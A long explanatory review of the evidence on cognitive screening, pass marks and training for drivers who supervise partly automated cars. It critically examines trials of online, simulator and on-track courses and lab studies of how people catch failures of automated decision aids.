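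This is the best evidence that a cognitive test in licensing can reduce crashes. The reduction is modest, at roughly 1.6% of the collisions that drivers aged 70 and over would have in 34 months at the study's average rate. It's also unclear whether the test identified unfit drivers. Anu Siren told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the study counts collisions per head of population and not per licence or per kilometre, so it can't show that unfit drivers left the road. Cancelling older people's licences at random would also reduce collisions per head. In the University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety*, Masao Ichikawa, the study's senior author, says the fall probably came from men who gave up their licences voluntarily or drove less, which is consistent with Siren's objection.

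The 2009 and 2017 results are also harder to compare because they use different denominators. The first evaluation counted crashes per licensed driver, so it would have missed a benefit that came from people giving up their licences.

The 959 injuries cannot simply be subtracted from the 3,670 collisions, because a collision may injure several people, and the driver may not be one of them. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists are also more often fatal than injuries to drivers. According to Ichikawa and colleagues' counts for 2005 to 2016, 5.4% of pedestrian and cyclist casualties aged 75 and over died, compared with 2.5% of driver casualties of that age.

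Dementia is only part of the problem. A Japanese government report found that more than half of the older drivers involved in accidents had normal cognitive function, according to *Cerebral gray matter volume identifies healthy older drivers with a critical decline*. This limits how many accidents could be prevented by removing the other drivers. The test could still be informative, since most older drivers have normal cognition and would account for many crashes even if their individual risk were low.

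Asking drivers whether they worry about their memory may pick up something that cognitive tests miss. Kurita, Doi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12,475 drivers aged 65 and over for *Motoric Cognitive Risk Syndrome and Traffic Incidents in Older Drivers in Japan*, and found that those who worried about their memory were more likely to have had a collision, whether or not tests showed any impairment. However, a crash might itself make people worry about their memory, and the question would stop being useful once people could lose their licence by answering honestly.

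### The Useful Field of View test

The Useful Field of View test is closer to driving than tests for dementia, which ask about dates and word lists. The useful field of view is the area from which a person can take in information without moving their head or eyes. People identify targets that appear very briefly on a computer screen, in three stages of increasing difficulty that measure processing speed, divided attention and selective attention.

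The UFOV test has an unusually good record with older drivers. Low scorers report more past crashes and go on to have more, and three meta-analyses concluded that scores consistently predict driving performance, according to *Different deployments of attentional breadth selectively predict UFOV task performance*. *Validation of a computerized driving simulator test of cognitive abilities* repeats a much-cited result that older drivers with low scores are 2.2 times as likely to crash in the next three years.

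That still isn't enough to justify a pass mark. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older drivers score low, and 9% of the other 800, or 72 drivers, crash within three years. Then about 20% of the low scorers, or 40 drivers, crash in the same period. Barring every low scorer would stop 160 people who wouldn't have crashed from driving, and nearly two-thirds of the drivers who crash would still be on the road.

*A Portable Platform for Evaluation of Visual Performance in Glaucoma Patients* found no clear link between crashes and scores on the divided-attention stage. Among its 114 drivers, slower scores went with slightly higher odds of a past crash, but the confidence interval ran from 28% lower odds to more than double. Only ten of the drivers had crashed, so the result is weak evidence against the test.

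The bigger gap is that the evidence comes from people driving by hand. Someone who takes in a scene quickly may do better when they look up and have two seconds to avoid a stopped car, but the test does not measure whether they will look up.

### Can people train to pass?

A pass mark would be less harsh if people who fail could build up the ability they lack, because failing might then be temporary. The best evidence that they can comes from ACTIVE, a large American trial of mental exercises for older adults. In *Cognitive training decreases motor vehicle collision involvement of older drivers*, Ball, Edwards and colleagues (2010) followed 908 drivers from the trial, whose average age was 73. Researchers had randomly assigned them to up to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group. In the speed exercises, which resemble the Useful Field of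 View test, people identify targets that are shown for shorter and shorter times.

Over the next six years, the speed and reasoning groups had roughly half the control group's rate of at-fault crashes, according to state records. The systematic review *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?* notes that memory training made no significant difference. The reduction is large for a few weeks of exercises, and it is much stronger evidence than a better simulator score because it comes from a randomised trial that measured real crashes.

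A longer follow-up, *Location Moderates the Effect of Cognitive Training on Crash Risk* (Wheeler, Bell and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. It tracked 2,170 ACTIVE participants for up to 20 years, during which 12.6% had an at-fault crash. Reasoning training no longer showed a benefit, and speed training showed one only in rural areas. There, it was associated with an 84% lower risk of a first at-fault crash, but the confidence interval ran from 27% to 96%, so the estimate probably rests on very few crashes. In urban areas the reduction was 11%, which was consistent with no effect. Wheeler and colleagues treat the difference as a reason to consider where drivers live. It could also mean that the overall effect is smaller than the first results suggested.

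Working memory is the ability with the best laboratory support as a test for supervisors, but none of the evidence above shows that people can train it. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from experiments on working memory training. People got better at working memory tasks like the ones they had practised, which psychologists call near transfer. Compared with people who had done some other activity, they showed no convincing evidence of far transfer, which is improvement on different tasks, in this case reasoning, reading and arithmetic. None of those outcomes was supervising a machine, but a benefit that did not extend to arithmetic would be unlikely to extend to supervising a Level 2 car.

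This is a problem for a licence test, because a driver who failed could practise similar puzzles at home, pass at the second attempt and be no safer. Over time the test would separate people who had practised from people who hadn't. Speed training could raise the same worry about the Useful Field of View test, although crash records suggest that at least some of that improvement is real. But *Effect of Speed of Processing Training on Older Driver Screening Measures* (Eramudugolla, Kiely and colleagues, 2017) describes the evidence that computerised training carries over to everyday activities as inconsistent.

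Practising driving may be a better use of time than training attention. In *The drive-wise project*, researchers randomly assigned 91 healthy drivers aged 62 to 87 to ten sessions in a driving simulator, to attention training, or to a control group. Both kinds of training improved scores on cognitive tests, but simulator training improved driving on real roads more than attention training did. Fourteen people dropped out, and the study measured driving skill, not crashes.

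### Who would lose out

The best argument for a pass mark is that drivers endanger other people. In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the stopped Honda died, and he had no say in who was supervising the car behind him. States already refuse licences to people who can't see well enough, and few people object. People with dementia often don't realise they have it, so leaving them to decide whether to drive will sometimes fail.

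Supporters of a pass mark can also argue that the driver's task has changed. Most licensed drivers showed an examiner that they could steer, brake and check their mirrors, but never that they could supervise an automated system doing the driving. A minimum standard for supervision seems reasonable in principle, and Yan and colleagues, after their experiment in Guangzhou, want cognitive testing of older drivers to continue for this reason. But a pass mark is justified only if a cognitive test measures whether drivers meet that standard, and the evidence that it does is poor.

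Public opinion in Japan favours stricter licensing for older drivers. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* reports that in a 2019 police survey of 2,000 people, 80% thought the licensing system for these drivers needed further revision. The paper suggests that negative views of older drivers and misunderstandings of their crash risk may be part of the reason.

A single pass mark for all drivers would still exclude mostly older people, even if it sounds fairer than a test for the over-75s. The older adults in Leidheiser's experiment scored about one standard deviation below the students on working memory. A mark that failed 10% of the students would fail about 39% of a group like these older adults. Yet with extra time, the older adults did about as well as the students when the automation failed. Drivers may not get extra time, but a licensing authority would still need stronger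 evidence than this experiment to bar four in ten such people. A pass mark could also be unfair to people with brain injuries or attention disorders, some of whom score badly on abstract tests but have learned to drive within their limits.

Matthew Rizzo, who led the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guidelines on dementia and driving, told The Hospitalist that age itself has weak and inconsistent effects, while cognitive and visual decline have large ones. The guidelines discourage screening by age and advise careful evaluation of people who already have a diagnosis. So he objects to using age to decide whom to screen, but is willing to judge individuals by their abilities.

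Drivers who failed the test would also lose mobility. People who stop driving tend to go out less and to become more depressed and less healthy, according to a systematic review reported in *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults*. Some of this is probably because ill people stop driving. When Siren and Haustein interviewed Danes who were 69 in 2009, those who later gave up their licences already had poorer health than those who renewed.

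A test also keeps some people who would have passed it off the road. According to the European Commission, many drivers, especially women, give up driving rather than face a medical examination or driving test. Siren and Meng cite several studies in which the women who gave up were healthy enough to continue. The pass-mark calculation leaves these people out. If 50 safe drivers in every 1,000 stayed away from the test, the number of safe people off the road at r = 0.43 would rise from 72 to nearly 120, and no more unsafe drivers would fail.

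The milder rule, which would ban low scorers only from using automation, avoids most of the lost mobility, but it sends people back to driving by hand, where slow reactions and a poor memory are also a handicap. Automation might prevent more of their crashes than it causes. The ban makes sense only if low scorers crash more often when supervising a car than when driving it themselves, and none of the studies described here compares the two. Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin's results suggest that which is safer depends partly on how often the system fails.

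Automatic emergency braking needs no supervision, so even a strict licensing authority would have no reason to deny it to anyone. *Association Between Older Drivers' Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan* notes that Japan recommends automatic braking for older drivers, along with devices that stop a car when the driver presses the wrong pedal. Rizzo thinks the 2010 guidelines may need to be reviewed because of such systems.

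### Alternatives to a pass mark

Denmark and Japan never relied on the score alone, but used it to decide who needed further assessment. In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers at r = 0.43, 28 unsafe and 72 safe drivers fail the test. If a second assessment correctly classifies 80% of each group, the authority bars about 22 unsafe drivers instead of 28, and about 14 safe drivers instead of 72. This assumes that the second assessment makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is optimistic. The second assessment also does nothing about the 72 unsafe drivers who passed the first test or the people who quit to avoid the process.

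A road test is the obvious second assessment. Since 2022, Japan has required one at renewal for drivers aged 75 and over who have committed certain violations in the previous three years. Road test results seem to reflect crash risk. In New Zealand, which used to test everyone over 80, Keall and Frith found in 2004 that each extra attempt a driver needed was associated with a one-third higher risk of an injury crash in the next two years.

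A road test of supervision would be harder to run. An examiner can't make a car's automation fail silently on a public motorway, and the system will probably work perfectly throughout the test. The examiner could check whether drivers watch the road and understand when the system will give up control, but most people will watch the road when an examiner is sitting next to them. A hazard perception test, in which people respond to developing dangers on video, would at least guarantee that there are dangers to respond to.

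An authority could also give low scorers restricted permission. Danish doctors could already recommend renewing a licence for a shorter period than usual. The authority could similarly let low scorers use automation only on roads within the system's operational design domain, or only at speeds at which its emergency braking works reliably. A wrong decision would then inconvenience a safe driver rather than take away their independence, so the authority could accept weaker evidence. The car could enforce such limits if it could identify the driver.

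Driver monitoring uses a camera to check where the driver is looking on every trip, so it doesn't depend on a prediction. It covers trips when an able driver is tired or choosing a charging station. It also treats drivers of all ages alike and takes nobody's licence away. The design of the system matters, though, because in San Antonio brief glances at the road were enough to reset the alerts. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road has noticed anything on it.

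## Trials of online and computer-based training for drivers

Training avoids the main drawback of a pass mark because it excludes nobody, and an online course is cheap enough to offer to every driver. Several teams have tested short courses for drivers of automated cars, and these courses reliably teach people what a system can't do. In two small simulator trials, trained drivers also made better decisions than drivers without relevant training, although the trials had conflicting results on whether a course works better than an owner's manual. None of the trials described here measured how drivers later supervised their own cars.

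### Learning when to switch the automation on

Drivers have to decide whether to switch on a car's automation before they can supervise it. A driver who uses it in thick fog, or on a road without lane markings, will have more failures to catch. In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) of the University of Southampton tried to teach this decision online. They borrowed the format of the hazard perception test that learner drivers take in Britain.

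The course used an imaginary car whose automation worked best on a dry, mostly straight motorway with clear lane markings, at 50 to 70 mph, and somewhat less reliably on dual carriageways or in light rain. Trainees read about these limits and about clues that a limit is approaching, such as road signs. They then watched 20 clips of ordinary driving, each 20 to 50 seconds long. After each clip, they rated how reliable the automation would be, said whether it was safe to switch on, and explained why. Written feedback then gave the right answer and described the hazard they should have seen.

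The researchers paired 96 drivers by age, by gender where possible, and by how strongly they believed that what happens on the road depends on their own actions. They randomly assigned one driver in each pair to read only a nine-page owner's manual and the other to read the manual and take the course. Everyone judged 20 clips before training and, after training and a five-minute break, 20 different clips. Drivers who took the course improved from an average of 9.8 correct answers to 17.8, while those who only read the manual improved from 11.1 to 13.9.

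The course group gained an average of 5.2 points more than the manual group, and the standard deviation of the gains within the groups was about 3.7. Dividing the first number by the second gives a Cohen's d of 1.41. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. Cohen's d is a different measure from d', which describes how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones.

However, drivers could have made a large gain on this test without learning to tell a safe road from an unsafe one. The right answer was "no" in 17 of the 20 clips, and the same was true of the clips in the course. A driver who had learned only that the answer is usually "no" could answer "no" every time and score 17, close to the course group's average. Only the course group could have learned this from feedback. Merriman and colleagues don't report separate scores for the safe and unsafe clips, so the total scores don't rule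 out this explanation.

The drivers' explanations suggest that they learned more than that. Before training, when clips showed worn or missing lane markings, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought it was safe to switch on the system and didn't mention the markings. After training, 39 drivers in the course group gave the markings as a reason not to switch it on, compared with 24 in the manual group. But the course group had also practised answering the same questions that the test used, so part of its advantage may have come from knowing the format.

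Trust in automation, measured on a scale from 35 to 175, fell by 7.5 points after the course and 4.4 after the manual, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It's also unclear whether the fall left people's trust better calibrated. Of the course's 20 clips, 17 show unsuitable roads, so people may come away with too little trust in a car that would cope well with most motorway journeys.

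### The same course in a simulator

People taking an online quiz can think for as long as they like and don't have to drive at the same time. To test whether the training carries over to driving, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, put 45 drivers in a simulator built around a stationary Land Rover. They randomly assigned 15 to no training, 15 to the owner's manual and 15 to the online course. This version of the course also taught an acronym, RUDPA, for the steps in switching on the automation (recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act).

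Each driver made five motorway drives. Thirty seconds into each drive, an alert signalled that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to switch it on or choose to keep driving by hand. Conditions were suitable for automation in two of the drives. In the other three, the driver met potholes, debris in the lane, or glare, which the researchers produced with a torch.

The table gives the number of drives in each category. The bottom row pools each group's decisions as if one person had made them all, and unsafe drives count as the failures that person had to catch.

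| | No training | Owner's manual | Online course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare: left the automation off (of 15) | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Debris: left it off (of 15) | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Potholes: left it off (of 15) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| All unsafe drives: left it off (of 45) | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Safe drives: left it off needlessly (of 30) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| d' | about 0.9 | about 1.3 | about 1.7 |

Both trained groups made significantly more correct decisions than the untrained group. Drivers who took the course had become better at distinguishing safe roads from unsafe ones, and they used the automation on safe roads as often as untrained drivers did. This largely resolves the concern about the online test that drivers had only learned to refuse the automation.

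The course didn't lead to significantly better decisions than the manual. The course group's higher d' depends on its having made three fewer needless refusals, and with three more its d' would fall to about 1.3. Some of the refusals counted as needless may not have been mistakes. Several drivers left the automation off because the traffic was heavy or other cars were behaving erratically, which the trial's rules counted as safe conditions. Merriman and colleagues accept that such caution can be sensible. With 15 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a moderate advantage for the course.

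Most of the benefit of training came from the drive in glare. The course produced 14 more correct refusals than no training, and 10 of them were in that drive. In the other unsafe drives, each trained group refused 17 times out of 30 and the untrained group refused 13 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the trial mainly shows that people avoid using automation in glare when they have just read that it is unreliable there, which is useful, but a manufacturer could give them that warning in one sentence.

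Ten of the 15 drivers who took the course still switched on the automation when the road had potholes, and none of them mentioned the road surface when explaining why. Of the 11 untrained drivers who made the same mistake, seven had noticed the damage but thought the automation could handle it. The trained drivers knew the rule, so they probably hadn't seen the potholes, but the researchers can't be sure because they didn't track eye movements. If the trained drivers did miss the potholes, the course helped people judge hazards without helping them notice them.

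Drivers who took the course reported less mental effort during the drives than those who read the manual. This might matter on a busy road, where a rule is more useful if it is easy to recall. But it was the only significant result among seven measures of workload, and the course took about 45 minutes, while most people read the manual in about 15.

Neither Southampton trial tested how well drivers supervise automation. In the simulator, the researchers ended each drive as soon as the driver had made a decision, so nobody had to watch the automation work. Even excellent training on when to switch it on might not have helped the San Antonio driver, because the hands-free system was available on that road.

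### Taking back control

*Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* comes closer to testing supervision. Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 36 drivers to 3M training, a user manual or a placebo course, then had them drive a simulated Level 2 car. In 3M training, trainees get something wrong, learn why, and practise until they get it right.

When the automation reached its limits, drivers with the 3M training took back control more effectively than either of the other groups and were more aware of the situation around them. The comparison with the placebo course is more convincing than a comparison with no training would be, because any course might make people try harder or expect something to go wrong.

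However, the trial was small, with 12 people per group if the groups were equal, so its results may exaggerate the true effect. The people who designed the training also tested it, so an independent team should run a larger trial before anyone bases a licensing rule on the finding.

The 3M training beat a manual and the Southampton course didn't, perhaps because drivers had different amounts of time to respond in the two trials. A driver with two minutes to decide has time to remember what a manual said, but practice may matter more when the car is about to leave its lane. Merriman and colleagues cite research by Boelhouwer and others that fits this explanation, in which reading about a partly automated car's abilities didn't help drivers decide when to take over. Another possibility is that training helps because drivers make mistakes or encounter failures during it.

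Sahaï and colleagues (2021) studied Level 3 takeovers on public roads and found that practice made drivers take over faster but did not improve where they looked. This is worrying because taking over faster would not have helped the drivers in the French simulator experiment who swerved into an occupied lane, and might have made things worse.

Sahaï and colleagues' practice would count as a success if reaction time were the only measure. Training that targets attention needs a different measure, such as whether drivers check the mirror before they steer. Researchers in Guangzhou have since worked on training drivers to move their attention back to the road (2026).

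### More knowledge, but no better decisions

Most courses are based on the assumption that drivers who understand a system better will use it better. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, tested this assumption in two experiments at Pennsylvania State University for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They measured what drivers knew before and after training, then watched what the same drivers did in a simulator.

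The training covered three systems. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. Lane keeping assistance nudges the car back when it drifts towards a lane marking. The third system combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering, which makes it Level 2.

In the first experiment, 60 drivers took the knowledge test and then watched a video about how to operate each system and where it stops being reliable. Twenty of them received no other training. Another 20 also learned about common problems among drivers, such as trusting the car too much and becoming distracted. The last 20 found out which of their test answers were wrong and discussed them with an experimenter.

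Averaged across the three systems, knowledge scores rose by 11 percentage points in each of the first two groups and by 19 in the feedback group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback works best. But the tests before and after training used the same questions, so the feedback group had already seen the correct answers. Some of the extra eight points may come from remembering those answers, and a fair comparison would have used new questions.

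In the simulator, drivers had to switch a system off when they thought it had reached a limit and leave it on otherwise. Between 68% and 72% of decisions were correct in every group, with no significant difference between them, even though the feedback group scored higher on knowledge.

The experiment shows only that the additions to the basic video made no detectable difference to decisions. It doesn't show that training is useless, because every driver had some. The Southampton simulator trial included an untrained group, and the difference between trained and untrained drivers was large. Teaching the basic facts may provide most of the benefit.

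The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. All the systems kept working normally, even in conditions the training had described as beyond their limits. Drivers who left adaptive cruise control on in a dark tunnel were marked wrong even though nothing bad happened. Only 43% of decisions in the tunnel were "correct", compared with 98% in heavy traffic, where the danger was obvious. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because they saw no sign of a problem.

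That is a reasonable response to a machine that appears to be working, and people may learn to misuse a real car in the same way. A system can work outside its operational design domain on many journeys before it fails on one. A course has to persuade drivers to act on a warning that their own experience keeps contradicting. Experience also contradicted the warnings given to drivers in Beggiato's on-road study, and they forgot the limitations they had only read about.

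One kind of extra content, on overtrust and distraction, did seem to help drivers keep a steadier position in the lane when a system reached its limit. Their position varied by 1.17 feet, compared with 1.38 feet after the basic video and 1.46 feet with feedback. The analysis treated roughly 350 measurements from 60 drivers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. As in the Tsukuba experiment, steadier steering does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

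### Videos, simulators and real cars

The second AAA experiment compared four ways of teaching the same material about the three systems to another 60 drivers. Some watched a video, and some worked through an interactive version that stopped to ask questions. The rest used a Hyundai Elantra on a one-mile test track, where they either drove it themselves or rode as passengers while an experimenter demonstrated the systems. The track had a work zone where barrels covered the lane markings, and a bend too sharp for the car to take safely unless the driver slowed down.

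The table combines the results for the three systems. Each group had 15 people, who each faced nine situations in the simulator afterwards.

| | Video | Interactive video | Real car, as passenger | Real car, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training | 71% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Knowledge after training | 85% | 89% | 93% | 89% |
| Correct decisions in the simulator (of 135) | 96 | 94 | 90 | 92 |

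Zhang and colleagues report that training in a real car improved knowledge more than video training did. Before statistical adjustment, scores rose by about 14 points in every group. The advantage appears only after adjusting for prior knowledge, age, education and driving experience. Some adjustment is sensible, since people who start with high scores have less room to improve, but an advantage that depends on it is a weak reason to hire a test track.

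Training in the real car did not lead to better decisions either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might prepare drivers better for situations like those on the track, while video might prepare them for a wider range. They call this evidence inconclusive, and their counts support that judgement. On the sharp bend with adaptive cruise control, 19 of the 30 video-trained drivers made the right decision, compared with 18 of the 30 trained in the car. In the work zone the figures were 17 and 18. The car-trained drivers did clearly better only on the bend with the Level 2 system, where 29 of them decided correctly, compared with 23 of the video-trained drivers. One such gap among nine situations could well be due to chance.

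People trained by video did slightly better in the six situations that the track hadn't included, making 131 correct decisions out of 180 compared with 117 for those trained on the track. That difference could also be due to chance, but a real advantage is plausible. An instructor can't produce fog or a rainstorm on demand, whereas a video can show both in a minute. If people learn to recognise the particular situations they have seen, video has the advantage of showing more of them, and it is also the cheaper format.

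People who had driven the real car themselves averaged 52 on a trust scale from 12 to 84, compared with 62 for passengers and 66 for people who had used the interactive video. However, they rated the systems as more useful than the passengers did. A first attempt at using unfamiliar controls may reduce people's confidence without discouraging them from using the systems. The experiment didn't compare trust with the systems' reliability, so it doesn't show which group's trust matched that reliability best.

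Other comparisons of formats disagree. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues review, Koustanaï and others found that drivers of cars with collision warnings understood the system better and behaved more safely when they practised in a simulator as well as reading a manual. Singer and Jenness found that people used a Level 2 system better after instruction in the vehicle than after a manual or video. Zahabi and others found that video worked better for women and simulator training for men. This result needs to be replicated before anyone designs separate courses.

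The best format may also depend on age. Merriman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sportillo and others in which drivers aged 56 and over responded to takeover requests more slowly than younger drivers after video training. After training with augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real world, the older drivers' reaction times were similar to those of drivers under 36. If this result is replicated, a single online course for everyone could fail to prepare some of the drivers licensing authorities worry about most, and a short practical session could help them more than a cognitive test would.

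Cost and uptake matter as much as small differences in effectiveness. Training in the Hyundai required a car, a closed track and an experimenter for every trainee. With travel, the session took about 1 hour 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour 20 minutes for the video groups. The Southampton course needed only an internet connection, though three drivers reported a poor one, and blurry clips may have hidden some hazards. Drivers can repeat an online course after a software update, but repeating track training would be expensive.

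People have to take a course for it to work. In the online trial, 12 of 112 drivers didn't finish the training and second test in time, even though the researchers were paying participants £10. Busy car buyers would probably be much less likely to take the training voluntarily. Manuals have the same problem. In a survey by Mehlenbacher and others, cited by Merriman and colleagues, 41% of drivers hadn't read theirs, and the rest had read only half of it on average.

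For this reason Merriman and colleagues argue that the realistic comparison is between their course and no training at all. They have a point, because few people will ever read a manual as attentively as the participants did. But this also means that much of the benefit could come from getting drivers to spend 15 minutes reading. One clear advantage of an online course is that it can record whether someone finished and which questions they got wrong, whereas a car company can't tell whether anyone has opened the manual.

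It might make sense to teach the facts in an online course and the controls in a short drive. Motoring clubs would be well placed to offer the drive, and Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving, has piloted training with them (report of September 2025). No trial described here compares the combination with either part alone, so it is unclear whether the drive would be worth the extra cost.

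### How far the benefits reach

The table sorts the trials by what they measured. Drivers gained knowledge in every trial that tested it, but evidence is scarcer for outcomes closer to safety on the road.

| Outcome | Who measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Merriman and colleagues (online trial); Merriman and colleagues (simulator trial); Zhang and colleagues | Better after training. The online course beat the manual on a video test, and drivers who took it gave fuller reasons in the simulator |
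| Trust | The same three, and Roberts and colleagues | Lower after the online course and the manual; no clear change in the Southampton simulator; "improved" after the 3M training; varied with format in the second AAA experiment |
| Simulated behaviour | Merriman and colleagues; Roberts and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Better decisions than with no training; better takeovers than with a manual or placebo; no difference in correct decisions between the AAA courses |
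| Driving on real roads | Sahaï and colleagues | Faster takeovers, but no improvement in where drivers looked |
| Real crashes | Nobody | No evidence |

The gap in the last row is due as much to the rarity of crashes as to any lack of interest, because a trial would need a very large number of drivers to detect a difference. The ACTIVE trial found a drop in at-fault crashes, but this doesn't fill the gap because its exercises didn't teach participants about automation.

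The second AAA experiment is the clearest example of drivers learning a system's limits and still driving unsafely. All 60 drivers had just learned that adaptive cruise control can't be relied on in sharp bends, and half of them had been round one on the track. After training, the four groups correctly answered between 85% and 93% of the questions about adaptive cruise control. Then 12 of the 60 drivers crashed on a sharp bend in the simulator. According to Zhang and colleagues, they apparently either didn't anticipate the bend or didn't realise that the car wouldn't slow down enough.

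Drivers can know that a system has limits without knowing whether it is about to reach one. A system actually failed only in heavy traffic, when it didn't keep its distance from the car ahead. Nine in ten drivers responded correctly, but eight crashed, some because they weren't sure whether their car would slow down and others because they braked too late.

Sometimes the gap between knowledge and behaviour comes from a poor measure of behaviour. In another situation, a vehicle ahead hid the lane marking, and drivers had to press a button to show that they recognised a limit of lane keeping assistance. Only 10 of the 60 did, although the drivers had answered about 90% of the questions about that system correctly. On a real road, a driver could stay safe by continuing to steer, without pressing anything. The only driver who crashed in that situation had switched the system off, as the scoring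 required, and then lost control.

Still, the hidden lane marking and the potholes in Southampton were both conditions the system couldn't handle, and drivers had to notice them in an ordinary-looking scene with nothing to prompt them. Drivers did much better when the danger was a queue of traffic. A course that lists what a system can't do, and then tests people on the list, doesn't teach them to spot those conditions while driving.

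## Experiments on what training scenarios should contain

A course that teaches drivers to spot a system's limits as they arise would have to change what trainees practise. Several experiments have tested individual elements of that practice. Some compared people who had experienced a failure with people who had only been told that one might happen. Others varied whether trainees knew what was coming. Experiencing failures and encountering them without warning both seem to help, but mainly with failures similar to those practised.

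### Warning people about failures or letting them happen

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran with a simulated spacecraft. Participants supervise a life-support system that keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, each of which shows its reading for 10 seconds. They also have two small side tasks. The aid can fail by raising no alarm when something breaks, or by naming the wrong fault.

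Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this task and later excluded one for not following instructions. They warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

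In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to react before the cabin reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the gap almost disappeared: 22% of the warned group failed to react, and 18% of the others, as before. The warned group had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. If people learn mainly from their first failure, it is much better for them to have it on a screen than while driving at 75 mph, which is a good argument for including failures in a driving course.

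Explanations appear to help less. In another experiment, 120 people searched X-ray images of baggage for prohibited items while an automated aid flagged suspicious objects. Half of them received an explanation of why such aids fail. This group took longer to respond but was no better at detecting the items.

Information can still change how people use an aid. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for underwater mines with an automated target recognition system. Those who knew how often the system gave false alarms trusted it more than those who didn't. Their readiness to report a mine, known as response bias, also stayed about the same whether the system gave few false alarms or many, while the uninformed group's readiness changed with the false alarm rate. A steady response bias is useful, but it doesn't show that people got better at telling mines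 from rocks.

### How long one failure stays with people

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger test with the same spacecraft and 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. If they sent the wrong repair order, the warning light stayed red, showing that the fault remained. The aid was then reliable for everyone until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't.

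An exact test suits counts this small better than the paper's test, and it gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the effect is plausible but not firmly established. The effect also appears to vary with how many correct diagnoses the students saw just before the final wrong one.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones (of 22) | Followed it after 20 correct ones (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
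| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

Nearly all of the benefit was among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the earlier failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the benefit fades. Manzey and colleagues interpret the effect as lasting, because in the longer sessions, students who had met a failure checked more of the necessary readings throughout than those who had not (97% compared with 92%). With 22 people in each condition, either interpretation could be right. Whether the benefit lasts matters a great deal for drivers, whose cars may handle thousands of situations correctly between failures.

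Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but people kept checking often throughout. A course could therefore make people check more without making them permanently distrust the machine.

Extra checking, unlike extra suspicion, could also raise d', because it gives people more evidence to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. If both groups rejected correct diagnoses at the same low rate, catching 95% of the final errors instead of 80% would raise d' by about 0.9. But Manzey and colleagues don't compare these rates, so this is only a possibility.

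### Checking without taking anything in

People can check thoroughly and still miss an error. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one, which 18 of the students followed. The fault wasn't hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than on readings that agreed with the aid, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when readings conflicted with the aid.

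The researchers stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment immediately after the final diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who made the error, six hadn't checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

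The same thing could happen to a driver who glances at the road every few seconds, and an exercise that gives credit for looking would reward this driver. Stopping the exercise and asking what was there is a better check. This is easy to do in an online course, by blanking a video and asking the trainee how far away the next vehicle was. No driver trial described so far has tested whether adding such questions makes people notice more.

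### Practice with one kind of failure

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who had practised with faults that the aid missed did no better than the other group when the aid named the wrong fault. At the end of the test, 74% of all the students accepted a wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the two groups. Practice had made students look at the gauges more often when the aid reported no fault, but it hadn't made them check its diagnoses more carefully.

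An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the opposite training and found a matching result. They report that people who practised with wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the gauges any more often when there was no alarm. About a fifth of the 24 participants, or around five people, followed the wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to show whether the extra checking prevented errors.

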